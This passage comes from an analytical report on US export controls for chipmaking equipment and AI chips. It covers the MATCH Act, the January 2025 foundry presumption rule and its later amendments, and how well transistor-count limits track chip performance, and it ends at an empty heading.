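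The larger difference is in the controls on factories. The US requires a license for any item, however ordinary, going to an advanced Chinese factory. Japan and the Netherlands mainly restrict listed equipment, and neither has a close equivalent of this rule. An American company may therefore lose a sale of unlisted equipment to a Japanese competitor that can still supply it.

BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024) added semiconductor controls to match those of partner countries. EUV masks and two kinds of advanced etching machine now need a US licence for every destination, with an exception for countries that have adopted equivalent controls.

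### Effects on Chinese chipmaking

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security called its earlier controls effective but reported that Chinese companies of concern were still buying equipment made outside the United States. The House Select Committee on China found in an October 2025 report that Chinese customers had spent about $38 billion in 2024 on equipment from five leading suppliers in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Much of this was legal trade with mature-node factories, and some was probably stockpiling ahead of new restrictions, so the total does not measure how much advanced capacity China gained.

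The progress of SMIC, China's largest foundry, is better evidence about the lithography limits. In 2023, Huawei released a phone with a processor SMIC had made on a 7 nm-class process, using DUV machines and multiple exposures instead of EUV. In late 2025, the analysis company TechInsights examined a chip from another Huawei phone, made on a newer SMIC process. People in the industry usually describe this process as 5 nm-class, although TechInsights found it less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

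This is roughly what one would expect from using multiple exposures. Without EUV, SMIC still moved past 14 nm, but it had to use more exposures, which take longer and create more chances for misalignment. The yield and cost cannot be inferred from a working phone chip. Large AI chips are also harder to make than phone chips, because one defect can ruin a much larger die. The controls may therefore limit how many AI chips SMIC can produce, even though they have not prevented it from making advanced chips.

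The Chinese equipment makers Naura and AMEC supply etching and deposition machines to many Chinese factories, but the country's lithography machines remain far behind ASML's. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese project had built a prototype EUV machine that generated the necessary light but had not yet produced working chips. A year earlier, BIS had cited China's funding of domestic equipment makers as a reason for more controls. Chinese leaders had wanted an independent chip industry for decades before the controls, but the controls have given Chinese factories a stronger reason to try local machines.

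### Proposals for country-wide controls

The House Select Committee concluded that treating advanced and mature factories differently left too many loopholes. It recommended that the United States and its allies restrict more equipment for all of China, as well as the components that Chinese companies need to build their own equipment. Under a country-wide rule, sellers would no longer have to find out what a factory makes or whether it shares a building with an advanced production line. The rule would also hurt factories that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and the companies that supply those factories.

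According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), the MATCH Act, now before Congress, would give allies 150 days to adopt comparable restrictions on exporting and servicing chipmaking equipment. If the US government found that an ally had not done so, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to equipment from that country. That would remove much of the deference that BIS now shows to the Dutch and Japanese systems.

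The main issue for ASML is immersion lithography. 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reported that the bill would affect sales of these machines to China and could cut off spare parts and maintenance for machines already there. A ban on servicing could have a faster effect than a ban on sales, since lithography machines need regular maintenance and adjustment to keep their overlay accurate. If the final law covered all immersion machines in China, the overlay limits of 1.50 and 2.40 nm would no longer matter for Chinese buyers.

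China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales this year, and up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML argues that a ban would backfire by speeding up the development of Chinese equipment. This argument is plausible for machines that Chinese companies can nearly make already, but weaker for immersion lithography, where they are further behind and existing controls already give them a strong incentive to catch up.

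European objections are partly about who decides on the controls. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, told reporters that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that the European system had no leakage, Xinhua reported. Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's optics, warned of disrupted supply chains and a disproportionate burden on European companies. The bill's supporters object mainly to sales that European rules allow, so an absence of leakage would not resolve their main concern.

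Supporters have tried to pass the bill through the defence act that Congress approves every year. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed versions of the act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

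On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), and congressional leaders expected to release the defence bill's text within days. The Dutch government was still trying to get the MATCH Act removed.

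## The January 2025 foundry rule, step by step

The equipment controls limit what Chinese factories can make, but a Chinese company can also order chips from a foundry abroad. BIS wrote the January 2025 rule to address those orders. A foundry or packaging company must now presume that a logic chip is a controlled AI chip if it is made on a 16/14 nm or more advanced process, or has non-planar transistors. It can drop the presumption only when a company that BIS trusts vouches for the chip.

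### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when a US rule on foreign-made chips took effect. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI processors, and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC told the US government and suspended shipments to a customer whose design matched the die. Reuters identified the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese design company with links to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and no public account explains how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei.

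The following month, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain AI chips of 7 nm or below to Chinese customers. In January 2025, alongside the foundry rule, BIS added 16 entities in China and Singapore to the Entity List, including Sophgo.

Estimates of the number of dies vary. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that officials had told the centre TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that nearly 3 million dies matched Sophgo's design. Neither figure comes from TSMC's published records. Huawei's newer Ascend 910C combines two dies, so 2 million dies could make up to a million processors. At the commonly reported speed of about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second each, a million processors would have roughly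 a thousand times the computing power that BIS now treats as significant at an overseas data centre.

In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The maximum penalty is twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion penalty would require transactions worth at least $500 million. TSMC does not seem to have paid a penalty close to that size by mid-2026. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) ranked the $252 million penalty imposed on Applied Materials in February 2026 as the second highest in BIS's history. The highest appears to be the $300 million that Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for shipping hard drives to Huawei.

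BIS has penalised other foreign suppliers of Huawei. In June 2026, it fined the German company Bosch about $36 million because two subsidiaries used American equipment to produce sensors and software that Bosch knew were for Huawei or its affiliates. BIS would find it harder to prove that TSMC knew its chips were for Huawei if the orders came from Sophgo, but it can also argue that a supplier ignored warning signs. Miller & Chevalier describe a 2025 case in which BIS alleged that Cadence, which sells chip-design software, had "reason to know" that a customer was an alias of a listed Chinese military university. Cadence pleaded guilty and faced $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures.

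### The 50-billion-transistor warning sign

The October 2023 "red flag" was an order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, and it applied whatever the customer claimed about performance. A foundry that received such an order had to investigate. If it could not resolve its doubts, it was supposed to ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

In the January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed its performance thresholds. The red flag did not help foundries identify those chips. A customer could also order a die just under the transistor limit and have another company combine it with others in a package that exceeded the thresholds. The memory, which is half of what the red flag describes, is added during packaging, so a foundry that delivers only wafers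 might never see it.

The rule closely fits the Sophgo case, in which a foundry knew its own process and its direct customer but apparently not where the dies would end up. The rule does not name TSMC, Sophgo or Huawei. BIS wrote only that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips "is not hypothetical", and that it had seen persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

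### What a foundry must presume

The presumption applies only to foundries and OSATs. A designer or distributor that later resells the same chip classifies it by its actual performance. The presumption also does not apply to certain computers and electronic assemblies that contain advanced chips, because these products have their own entries on the control list. In practice, the presumption mostly affects deliveries from a foundry to a designer or a packaging company.

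The foundry must treat a chip that triggers the presumption as a 3A090.a item, the higher of two performance tiers in the entry for advanced computing chips. It must also presume that the chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres. 3A090 exempts chips for other uses unless their performance reaches the entry's top threshold, so without this second presumption a customer could claim the exemption for a mid-performance data-centre chip by describing it as a part for cars or games. The second presumption also means that the foundry must initially treat even a 5 nm phone processor as an AI chip.

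At first, chips under the presumption needed a licence for every destination in the world, including transfers within one country. TSMC would have needed a licence to hand a presumed AI chip to a packaging company elsewhere in Taiwan. The notice's table wrongly applied the worldwide requirement to everything in 3A090 except 3A090.a. The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the table in February 2025 and explained that the worldwide requirement applied to chips under the presumption, while other 3A090.a chips needed a licence only for listed groups of countries.

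In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the worldwide licence requirement. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to the older country groups, which include China, Russia and Vietnam. They also need one for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. In those five countries, shipments to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them. Shipments to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China need a licence wherever the company is located.

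### Who can vouch for a chip

Under the January 2025 rule, foundries and OSATs could overcome the presumption with a designer's statement about performance, a transistor count from the foundry, or a transistor count from an approved OSAT. The table has four rows because two kinds of designer can make the statement. BIS narrowed some of these options in November 2026.

| Who vouches | What the company states | Who qualifies |
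|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | The chip's performance and performance density put it outside 3A090.a | A designer on BIS's list |
| Authorized designer | The same | A designer in Taiwan or certain partner countries, with no parent in China, that agrees to extra reporting |
| Foundry | The package's transistor count is below the limit | A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo |
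| Approved OSAT | The same | A packaging company on BIS's list |

An approved designer's datasheet is enough to establish whether a chip belongs in 3A090.a, however many transistors the chip has. If the datasheet shows that it does, the foundry follows the ordinary rules for 3A090.a chips. The foundry may still be able to use the Advanced Compute Manufacturing licence exception, which lets companies ship these chips for development, production or storage. The recipient must be a private company outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, with no parent company in any of those places. For 3A090.a chips, the exception applies only if the designer is approved or authorized.

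The first list of approved designers had 33 names. Most were predictable, such as Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, but it also included Boeing, Tesla and the payments company Block. BIS's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* is the equivalent list for OSATs. It started with 24 names, including Amkor and ASE but also the chipmakers TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

To join either list, a company sends BIS a request with details of its ownership, any relationship with governments or militaries, and the advanced chips it expects to handle. It must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials. A committee of government agencies considers the company's record on export controls, its ability to prevent diversion and its relationships with other companies. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot join, because BIS thinks they could come under pressure to give foundries false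 information. This excludes packaging companies such as JCET. A company that is refused faces no new licence requirement and can apply again.

A foundry can vouch for a chip's transistor count only if it packages the chip outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The January 2025 text has no such condition for an approved OSAT, so on a plain reading, one with a plant in China could package the chip there and still vouch for the count. BIS may have thought that vetting the company was enough.

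### Limits that change with the year

The foundry or OSAT estimates the count by adding up the advanced logic dies in the package. The January 2025 limit is 30 billion transistors, with higher limits in some years for packages without high-bandwidth memory. Taken literally, the text gives these limits:

| Year of shipment | With high-bandwidth memory | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
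| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The increases presumably allow for ordinary chips, such as phone and laptop processors, getting larger. The drop in 2028 looks like a mistake. BIS wrote that the 35 billion limit applies to shipments "completed in 2027" and the 40 billion limit to those in 2029 or later, leaving out 2028. It probably meant the 35 billion limit to cover both 2027 and 2028.

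The law firm WSGR groups the conditions differently. In its summary, a foundry must attest to two facts, the first being that either the transistor count is below 30 billion or the package has no high-bandwidth memory. A package without the memory would meet this condition at any transistor count. The layout of the notice supports the reading in the table, where the absence of memory helps only in combination with one of the higher limits.

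Another passage has the transistor limits backwards, although BIS promoted the rule as giving foundries bright lines. As written, it requires foundries to presume that a chip is in 3A090.a if its package has *fewer* than 30 billion transistors, which contradicts the exceptions just before it. BIS's explanation at the front of the notice uses "exceeding", so the intention is clear, but the February 2025 correction reprinted the error.

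### Authorized designers and their paperwork

Most of the world's chip designers were not among the 33. BIS did not want to stop their orders while it vetted them, so it let foundries treat many of them as "authorized" without prior review. An authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that cooperate with the United States on export controls. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent can be located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Israel, Singapore and Malaysia are outside the eligible groups, so a designer based there has to join the approved list or rely on a transistor count.

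The designer gives the foundry information about itself, and the foundry completes a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions. Several concern whether the designer is a real company: whether it lacks a website, whether its phone number has another country's code, or whether company records contradict its claims about its size. Others concern whether its managers overlap with those of a listed company, whether it is overpaying, and whether a freight forwarder is the final destination. Each "yes" is a red flag until the foundry resolves it.

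The form sometimes covers more than the eligibility rules do. A Dutch designer with a Chinese subsidiary can be authorized because its ultimate parent is Dutch. But the foundry must state on the form whether any company in the designer's corporate hierarchy is headquartered in China, so it would have to answer "yes" and explain why the subsidiary is not a concern.

Every quarter, the foundry sends BIS the form and a list of the chips it sold to each authorized designer that fall, or are presumed to fall, under 3A090.a, with product names and quantities. BIS requires foundries to report because only a few can make such chips, while many companies design them. The reports let BIS look for patterns that a single foundry could not see, such as a small company placing large orders with two foundries at once.

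This is the weakest exception, because the foundry can rely on an authorized designer's own statement about its chip, even though BIS has not vetted the designer and no one has to count the transistors. A Taiwanese shell company with a working website and plausible records might pass. BIS argued that companies in these places are less likely to lie, since their governments share its interest in preventing diversion. It also noted that these companies account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so a stricter rule would have disrupted much more trade.

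The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant the arrangement to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, only designers that had applied for the approved list would have stayed authorized, and only for 180 days after applying. Six days before that date, BIS postponed the change to 31 December 2026 to give designers more time to apply and itself more time to process applications.

A designer that applies on 31 December 2026 stays authorized until 29 June 2027. One that applied in May 2026 and is still waiting for a decision would already have used up its 180 days, so on a literal reading it would lose its status as soon as the deadline passed. BIS can avoid leaving early applicants worse off than late ones by deciding the early applications before the deadline.

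### A 7 nm order from an unlisted designer

Suppose a start-up in Singapore, with no Chinese owners, asks TSMC to make an AI chip for security cameras. The chip has one 7 nm die of 300 square millimetres and no high-bandwidth memory. The rule, as BIS wrote it in January 2025, would have applied to the order as follows.

1. TSMC is a foundry and the die is a 7 nm logic chip with FinFETs, so TSMC must presume that it belongs in 3A090.a.
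2. TSMC checks the designer. The start-up is not on the approved list, and Singapore is not among the places where a designer can be authorized. Its datasheet therefore cannot overcome the presumption, even if the datasheet is accurate.
3. TSMC estimates the count. At about 90 million transistors per square millimetre, the die has 27 billion, which is below the limit.
4. If TSMC packages the chip in Taiwan, it can attest to the count itself. If ASE does the packaging, ASE can attest to it. Either way, the presumption falls away and TSMC can deliver the chip without a licence, provided that it has no other reason for suspicion.

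If the start-up picks a cheaper packaging company that is not on BIS's list, the presumption stands even though the chip is identical, because nobody involved can vouch for its transistor count. The presumption also stands if the start-up puts two of the dies in one package, because the count rises to 54 billion. In either case, TSMC would need a licence, and it could not use the exception for chip manufacturing because the designer is neither approved nor authorized.

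The start-up's position got worse in November 2026. Singapore now requires a licence for advanced AI chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in such places. The Korean newspaper ETNews called this a sharp cut to the approved-OSAT "fast track", which foundries had used to quickly handle orders from designers in third countries. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) says the purpose was to stop Chinese companies from using shell companies in those countries. The start-up can therefore no longer rely on ASE's word. Its safest course is to apply for the approved list, but until BIS decides, TSMC may need a licence even for the single-die version.

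A Dutch start-up with the same chip could become an authorized designer by giving TSMC the information for the vetting form, and its datasheet would then be enough. Its easier treatment would come entirely from where the two companies are based.

### A 28 nm order

If the start-up instead orders its chip on a planar 28 nm process, the presumption never arises, because the die is not at 16/14 nm or below and its transistors are flat. The foundry does not have to check whether the designer is approved, count transistors or find out who will package the chip. This holds even if the start-up puts ten large dies in each package, because the transistor count includes only advanced dies, so the total would be zero.

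The order is outside the presumption even if the designer is Chinese. The foundry must still check the Entity List, and it cannot ignore signs that the finished chip exceeds the performance thresholds, which apply to chips from any process, but it has to notice those signs itself. A foundry that does nothing must treat a 7 nm chip as controlled, but it can ship a 28 nm chip if it has no reason for suspicion.

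### The rule in December 2026

The foundry rule remains in force. Miller & Chevalier wrote in mid-2026 that it was still in effect, unlike the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS removed most of the doubt in November by amending the foundry presumption in the same document that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS kept the licence exception for chip manufacturing, and Morrison Foerster report that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips also kept its worldwide scope.

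The November changes affect foundries and OSATs that handle chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized. Their remaining options depend on where the designer, or its ultimate parent, is based. The changes took effect on 19 November 2026, but BIS may still revise them because it is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

The approved lists can grow, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can suspend or remove a company. In April 2026, BIS forecast for its paperwork estimates that its extension would add 20 approved designers to the original 33, for a total of 53. A foundry has to check the current list before each order because it can't rely on an approval that a designer has lost.

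### Costs and effects

BIS predicted that the rule would take little work to follow. It expected 375 more licence applications a year, and 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. For the April 2026 extension, it allowed about half an hour for each additional advisory-opinion request. These estimates seem too low, because a foundry needs more than 14 minutes to find out who owns a start-up and whether its managers also work for a listed company. They also leave out the cost of lost or delayed orders.

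TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors on the day the rule was published that its effect looked manageable. He said TSMC was applying for permits for affected customers and expected approval for chips with uses such as cars or industrial equipment. Within weeks, Chinese trade media reported that TSMC had told Chinese designers it would withhold chips of 16 nm and below unless an approved OSAT packaged them. If the reports were accurate, the rule was already diverting packaging work from Chinese companies to their foreign competitors.

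South Korean companies could lose business because of the November 2026 changes. The reported concern is about Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies, several of which are on the approved list. The packaging companies had benefited because foreign designers needed an approved company to package their chips. If a packaging company's statement no longer clears an order from Southeast Asia, Samsung may lose the order, and the packaging company would then lose the packaging work.

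The rule did not end Chinese AI companies' use of foreign foundries. Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) reported in November that several Chinese AI chip companies had still been using the supply chains of Samsung and TSMC. This could have been legal, because the January 2025 wording allowed a Chinese designer to order a 7 nm AI chip with 25 billion transistors if the foundry or an approved OSAT packaged it and confirmed the transistor count. Weak enforcement may also have let some orders through. Caixin's report does not establish how much each factor contributed.

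Caixin expected the November changes to hurt Chinese AI model developers and help China's chip designers, foundries and equipment makers. For designers, the benefit depends on whether they can get manufacturing capacity in China. A designer that loses access to TSMC must either compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited advanced output or redesign its chip for an older process that the presumption does not cover.

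## How the transistor count is calculated and what it measures

When a foundry cannot rely on a designer's datasheet, the need for a licence can depend on how many transistors the package holds. Nobody counts them one by one. The foundry or packaging company multiplies the area of each die by the transistor density of the process that produced it, and adds up the results:

aggregated approximated transistor count = (area of die 1 × density of its process) + (area of die 2 × density of its process) + …

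The sum includes only advanced logic dies. Suppose a package holds a 400 mm² computing die made at 7 nm, a 300 mm² die made at 16 nm that handles connections, and a 500 mm² planar die made at 28 nm underneath them. At about 91 million transistors per square millimetre for 7 nm and 29 million for 16 nm, the first die counts as 36.5 billion transistors and the second as 8.7 billion. The third counts as zero because it is not an advanced logic die, so the total is 45.2 billion.

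Memory dies count as zero too. A Micron flash module has 5.3 trillion transistors according to PCIM's *Final transistor count update of 2025*, far more than any processor on a single die, but none of them would be counted. The treatment of high-bandwidth memory is less clear. Each stack sits on a base die that controls it, and memory makers have started to produce these base dies on FinFET logic processes. Read literally, the definition seems to include such base dies.

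When a foundry or an approved outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company vouches for a packaged chip's total transistor count, that count must be below 30 billion. If the chip has no high-bandwidth memory, the limit is 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

### Two ways to estimate a die

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets the company choose between two methods for each die. The first is the multiplication above. BIS warns that the result "may be significantly higher than the true transistor count", but reasons that if the estimate is below the limit, the true count must be too. The second method, for borderline cases, is to run standard design-checking software on the layout file and use its output to estimate the number of transistors, including "passive" ones. BIS does not define "passive", but it probably means transistors that do no switching, such as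 those that designers add to fill gaps or steady the voltage.

The first method overstates the transistor count of most large processors. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm AI chip from 2020, has an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives an estimate of 75 billion transistors. Nvidia puts the real number at 54 billion. WikiChip's *Transistor Density* calls the average number of transistors per unit area of a finished die its effective density. For the A100, this is about 66 million per square millimetre, well below the 91 million usually given for the process.

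BIS defines a process's density as the number of transistors that "can be fabricated" per square millimetre, but doesn't specify the kind of circuit. Engineers usually quote density for a mix of logic cells. In 2017, Intel proposed a standard mix, weighted 60 percent towards a simple logic gate and 40 percent towards a more complicated cell that stores one bit. It reported memory separately because it is much denser. On TSMC's 7 nm process, a six-transistor memory cell occupies 0.027 square micrometres, which gives a density of 222 million transistors per square millimetre, excluding the circuits that control the memory. A foundry that took BIS's definition literally could use that figure and calculate 30 billion transistors for an area of only 135 square millimetres.

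An estimate based on the ordinary logic density can be too low for a chip with a lot of memory on the die. The first processor from Groq, an American AI chip company, has 26.8 billion transistors in 725 square millimetres of 14 nm silicon, or 37 million per square millimetre. Comparable 14 nm logic has about 33 million per square millimetre, which would give an estimate of about 24 billion. Both totals are below 30 billion, so the error is harmless here, but BIS's assurance that the first method errs on the high side does not always hold.

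A foundry needs the customer's permission to settle a borderline case with the second method if its contract bars it from analysing the design file. An OSAT can measure a die, but even for the first method it has to ask the foundry which process made the die.

### Where the limits came from

The Bureau of Industry and Security did not publish a calculation showing how it chose the limit of 30 billion transistors, down from 50 billion in its earlier warning sign. It also gave no reason for raising the limit in 2027 and 2029. It did write that a package below the limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip if an approved OSAT has confirmed the count.

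The higher limits for packages without high-bandwidth memory make some sense, because most data-centre AI chips depend on that memory. A processor running a large model has to read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory over and over, and ordinary memory is often too slow to keep up with a big processor.

The limit is scheduled to rise more slowly than the industry's transistor counts. An increase from 30 to 40 billion between 2025 and 2029 is about 7 percent a year. According to Wikipedia's *Transistor count*, the number of transistors on a chip has roughly doubled every two years, which would turn 30 billion into 120 billion over the same period. Transistor counts in phone processors have grown more slowly than that, but still faster than the limit. Apple's A13 had 8.5 billion transistors, according to PhoneArena's *Intel says it will stuff one trillion transistors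 into a package*, and the A17 Pro had 19 billion four years later, an increase of about 22 percent a year. Apple's M4, introduced in 2024 for tablets and laptops, has 28 billion. If BIS keeps to its schedule, more ordinary chips will exceed the limit every year.

### How much silicon holds 30 billion transistors

The table uses commonly cited density estimates for TSMC's processes. The 3 nm figure is the roughest, because TSMC sells several versions.

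| Process | Density (million per mm²) | Area for 30 billion (mm²) | Area for 40 billion (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 28.9 | 1,038 | 1,384 |
| 7 nm | 91.2 | 329 | 439 |
| 5 nm | 138 | 217 | 290 |
| 3 nm | About 200 | 150 | 200 |

A single lithography exposure covers at most 858 square millimetres, so an ordinary 16 nm die cannot hold more than about 25 billion transistors by this formula. The foundry presumption covers 16 nm chips, but a foundry that packages one such die can always attest that it is below the transistor limit. Only a package with at least two large 16 nm dies would exceed that limit. Cerebras, an American company on BIS's list of approved designers, avoids the limit on exposure size by connecting neighbouring exposures on an uncut wafer. Its WSE-3, which PCIM also lists, has 4 trillion transistors.

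The limit allows a die just over a third of the maximum size at 7 nm, and less than a fifth at 3 nm. This fits the purpose of the rule, because a chip of the same area can do more computation on a newer process.

The count also covers chips that consist of several dies, while a limit on each die would have missed the shift to such chips. According to an engineering article on the website of the circuit-board supplier ALLPCB, AI training processors already fill the exposure area with roughly 100 billion transistors, so designers have to join dies to add more. The article projects processors with more than a trillion transistors within a decade.

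### The count against real chips

The transistor count is meant to indicate whether a chip belongs in 3A090.a. That entry covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of die made with non-planar transistors.

The next table compares the two measures as if an unlisted designer had ordered each chip. Nvidia, AMD and Apple are actually approved designers, so foundries can rely on their datasheets. The TPP figures are calculated from published peak speeds, except for Apple's, which are estimates.

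| Chip | Process | Transistors (billion) | TPP | TPP per billion transistors | Result with a 30 billion limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 12 nm | 21 | 2,000 | 95 | Correctly cleared |
| Nvidia A100 | 7 nm | 54 | 4,990 | 92 | Correctly caught |
| Nvidia H100 | 5 nm class | 80 | 15,800 | 198 | Correctly caught |
| Nvidia H20 | 5 nm class | 80 | 2,370 | 30 | False alarm |
| Nvidia L4 | 5 nm class | 36 | 1,940 | 54 | Correctly caught |
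| AMD MI325X | 5 and 6 nm | 153 | 20,900 | 137 | Correctly caught |
| Apple M4 | 3 nm | 28 | About 500 | 18 | Correctly cleared |
| Apple M3 Ultra | 3 nm | 184 | 1,000 to 1,500 | Under 10 | False alarm |
| Groq's first processor | 14 nm | 27 | 6,000 | 224 | Miss |
| Taalas HC1 | 6 nm | 53 | Not published | Unknown | Caught, but hard to classify |

The count works well for Nvidia's main AI chips, which are probably the kind of product BIS had in mind. The clearest false positive is the M3 Ultra, a desktop processor that has more than twice as many transistors as an H100 but less than a tenth of its TPP.

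The H20 is a false alarm only when judged by TPP. Nvidia designed it for China by disabling most of the H100 silicon's computing capacity, which put the chip's performance just outside 3A090. But the H20 kept very fast memory, which makes it good at running trained models, and in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the chip anyway. The transistor count was arguably a better warning sign here than TPP.

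Groq's processor is the most important chip that the transistor count misses. It has fewer than 30 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory, yet its TPP is well above 4,800. A foundry that packaged a similar chip for an unknown designer could truthfully attest to the count, and the presumption would no longer apply. The chip would still belong in 3A090.a, so the foundry could not lawfully ship it to China if it knew the real performance, but the presumption exists for cases in which the foundry does not know it.

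Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre chip without high-bandwidth memory, could escape the transistor limits as they rise, even though its performance density of about 6.6 places it in 3A090.a. It has 35.8 billion transistors, which is above the limit for 2027 but below the one for 2029. Multiplying its area of 294 square millimetres by 138 million transistors per square millimetre gives almost 41 billion, which is over the 2029 limit, so the foundry would have to count the transistors from the layout file to clear it.

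The HC1, from the Canadian start-up Taalas, fits the comparison poorly. Taalas built the weights of one language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, into the circuit, so the chip does not have to fetch them from memory. It produces about 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second for one user. With 8 billion weights and two operations per weight for each token, that is about 270 trillion operations per second, or a TPP of roughly 2,200 if the operations are 8 bits long. BIS uses the theoretical peak, which could be higher. Many of the chip's transistors store a model that the buyer cannot replace, so a large order would provide a lot of capacity to run that model but almost none to train another.

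Chips could also fall under 3A090.a with far fewer transistors than any of these. If an engineer scaled down the H100 and kept its proportions, its performance density would stay at about 19, and its TPP would remain above 1,600 down to 8 billion transistors. A scaled-down A100 would stay in 3A090.a down to about 17 billion. Real designs do not scale this neatly, because some circuits stay the same size. Still, BIS objected to the 50 billion warning sign because chips below it can exceed the performance thresholds, and that objection also applies to 30 billion.

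### Why transistors and computation diverge

The chips in the table range from under 10 to 224 units of TPP per billion transistors, partly because they use their transistors for different things. According to Wikipedia, most transistors in a modern microprocessor are in its cache, the fast memory on the die. A megabyte of this memory takes about 50 million transistors. Groq put 230 megabytes on its chip, so about 11 billion of the chip's 27 billion transistors store data. The remaining 16 billion do all the arithmetic and everything else, which makes the chip's TPP more striking.

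General-purpose chips also contain circuits that contribute little or nothing to TPP. The M3 Ultra has processor cores for ordinary software, graphics and video hardware, and connections for displays and storage, and many of these are idle at any given moment. AMD's Versal VP1802, which PCIM lists at 92 billion transistors, is a chip that customers configure after buying it, so it needs many of those transistors to hold the configuration and route signals.

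Number format also affects how much TPP a chip gets from its transistors. The size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the length of its inputs, so an 8-bit multiplier needs about a quarter of the transistors of a 16-bit one. An 8-bit operation counts half as much toward TPP, so using the shorter format gives a designer about twice as much TPP from the same transistors. Groq's chip has a TPP of 6,000 at 8 bits and about 3,000 at 16. The V100, which is from a similar manufacturing generation, is fastest at 16 bits and also has hardware for the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use.

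TPP also rises in proportion to clock speed, while the transistor count stays the same. Groq's figure of 6,000 assumes 900 million cycles per second. At 1.25 billion, a speed that Groq's engineers also described, the same chip would have a TPP of about 8,200. A foundry cannot determine the clock speed from a die's area, and a customer can change it later, within the limits of power and cooling.

BIS does not use transistor counts when it already knows the product. Its January 2026 rule on finished chips for China set the boundary for case-by-case review at a TPP of 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify, although the MI325X has almost twice as many transistors as the H200.

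### Systems of several packages

The count includes only the transistors inside a single package. Two packages with 29 billion transistors apiece are each below the limit, even if the customer solders them side by side on one board. BIS's October 2023 warning sign was broader in this respect, because it also applied to a computer or electronic assembly with more than 50 billion transistors in total.

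Groq reportedly ran Llama 2 70B, a larger model from Meta, on 576 chips because each could store only a small part of the weights. Each package had fewer than 30 billion transistors, but together they had about 15 trillion and a TPP of almost 3.5 million, as much as roughly 220 H100s.

When a computation is divided in this way, signals between packages use more energy and take longer than signals within one, and each package needs its own share of the board, power supply and cooling. This usually hinders training more than running a finished model, because in training the chips have to exchange updates to the weights as well as intermediate results. If a designer were limited to 29 billion transistors per package and matched the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors, each package would have a TPP of about 5,700. A buyer would need about 2,100 of these packages to reach the total TPP of 12 million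 that BIS treats as significant at an overseas data centre, compared with about 760 H100s. That is inconvenient, but a well-funded buyer could manage it.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS does add up computing power across packages in that data-centre control, and even across linked sites. It can do so because the operator knows how many chips it has installed, whereas a foundry knows only what it has shipped, and its customer may also be ordering from other foundries.

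### What a foundry can verify

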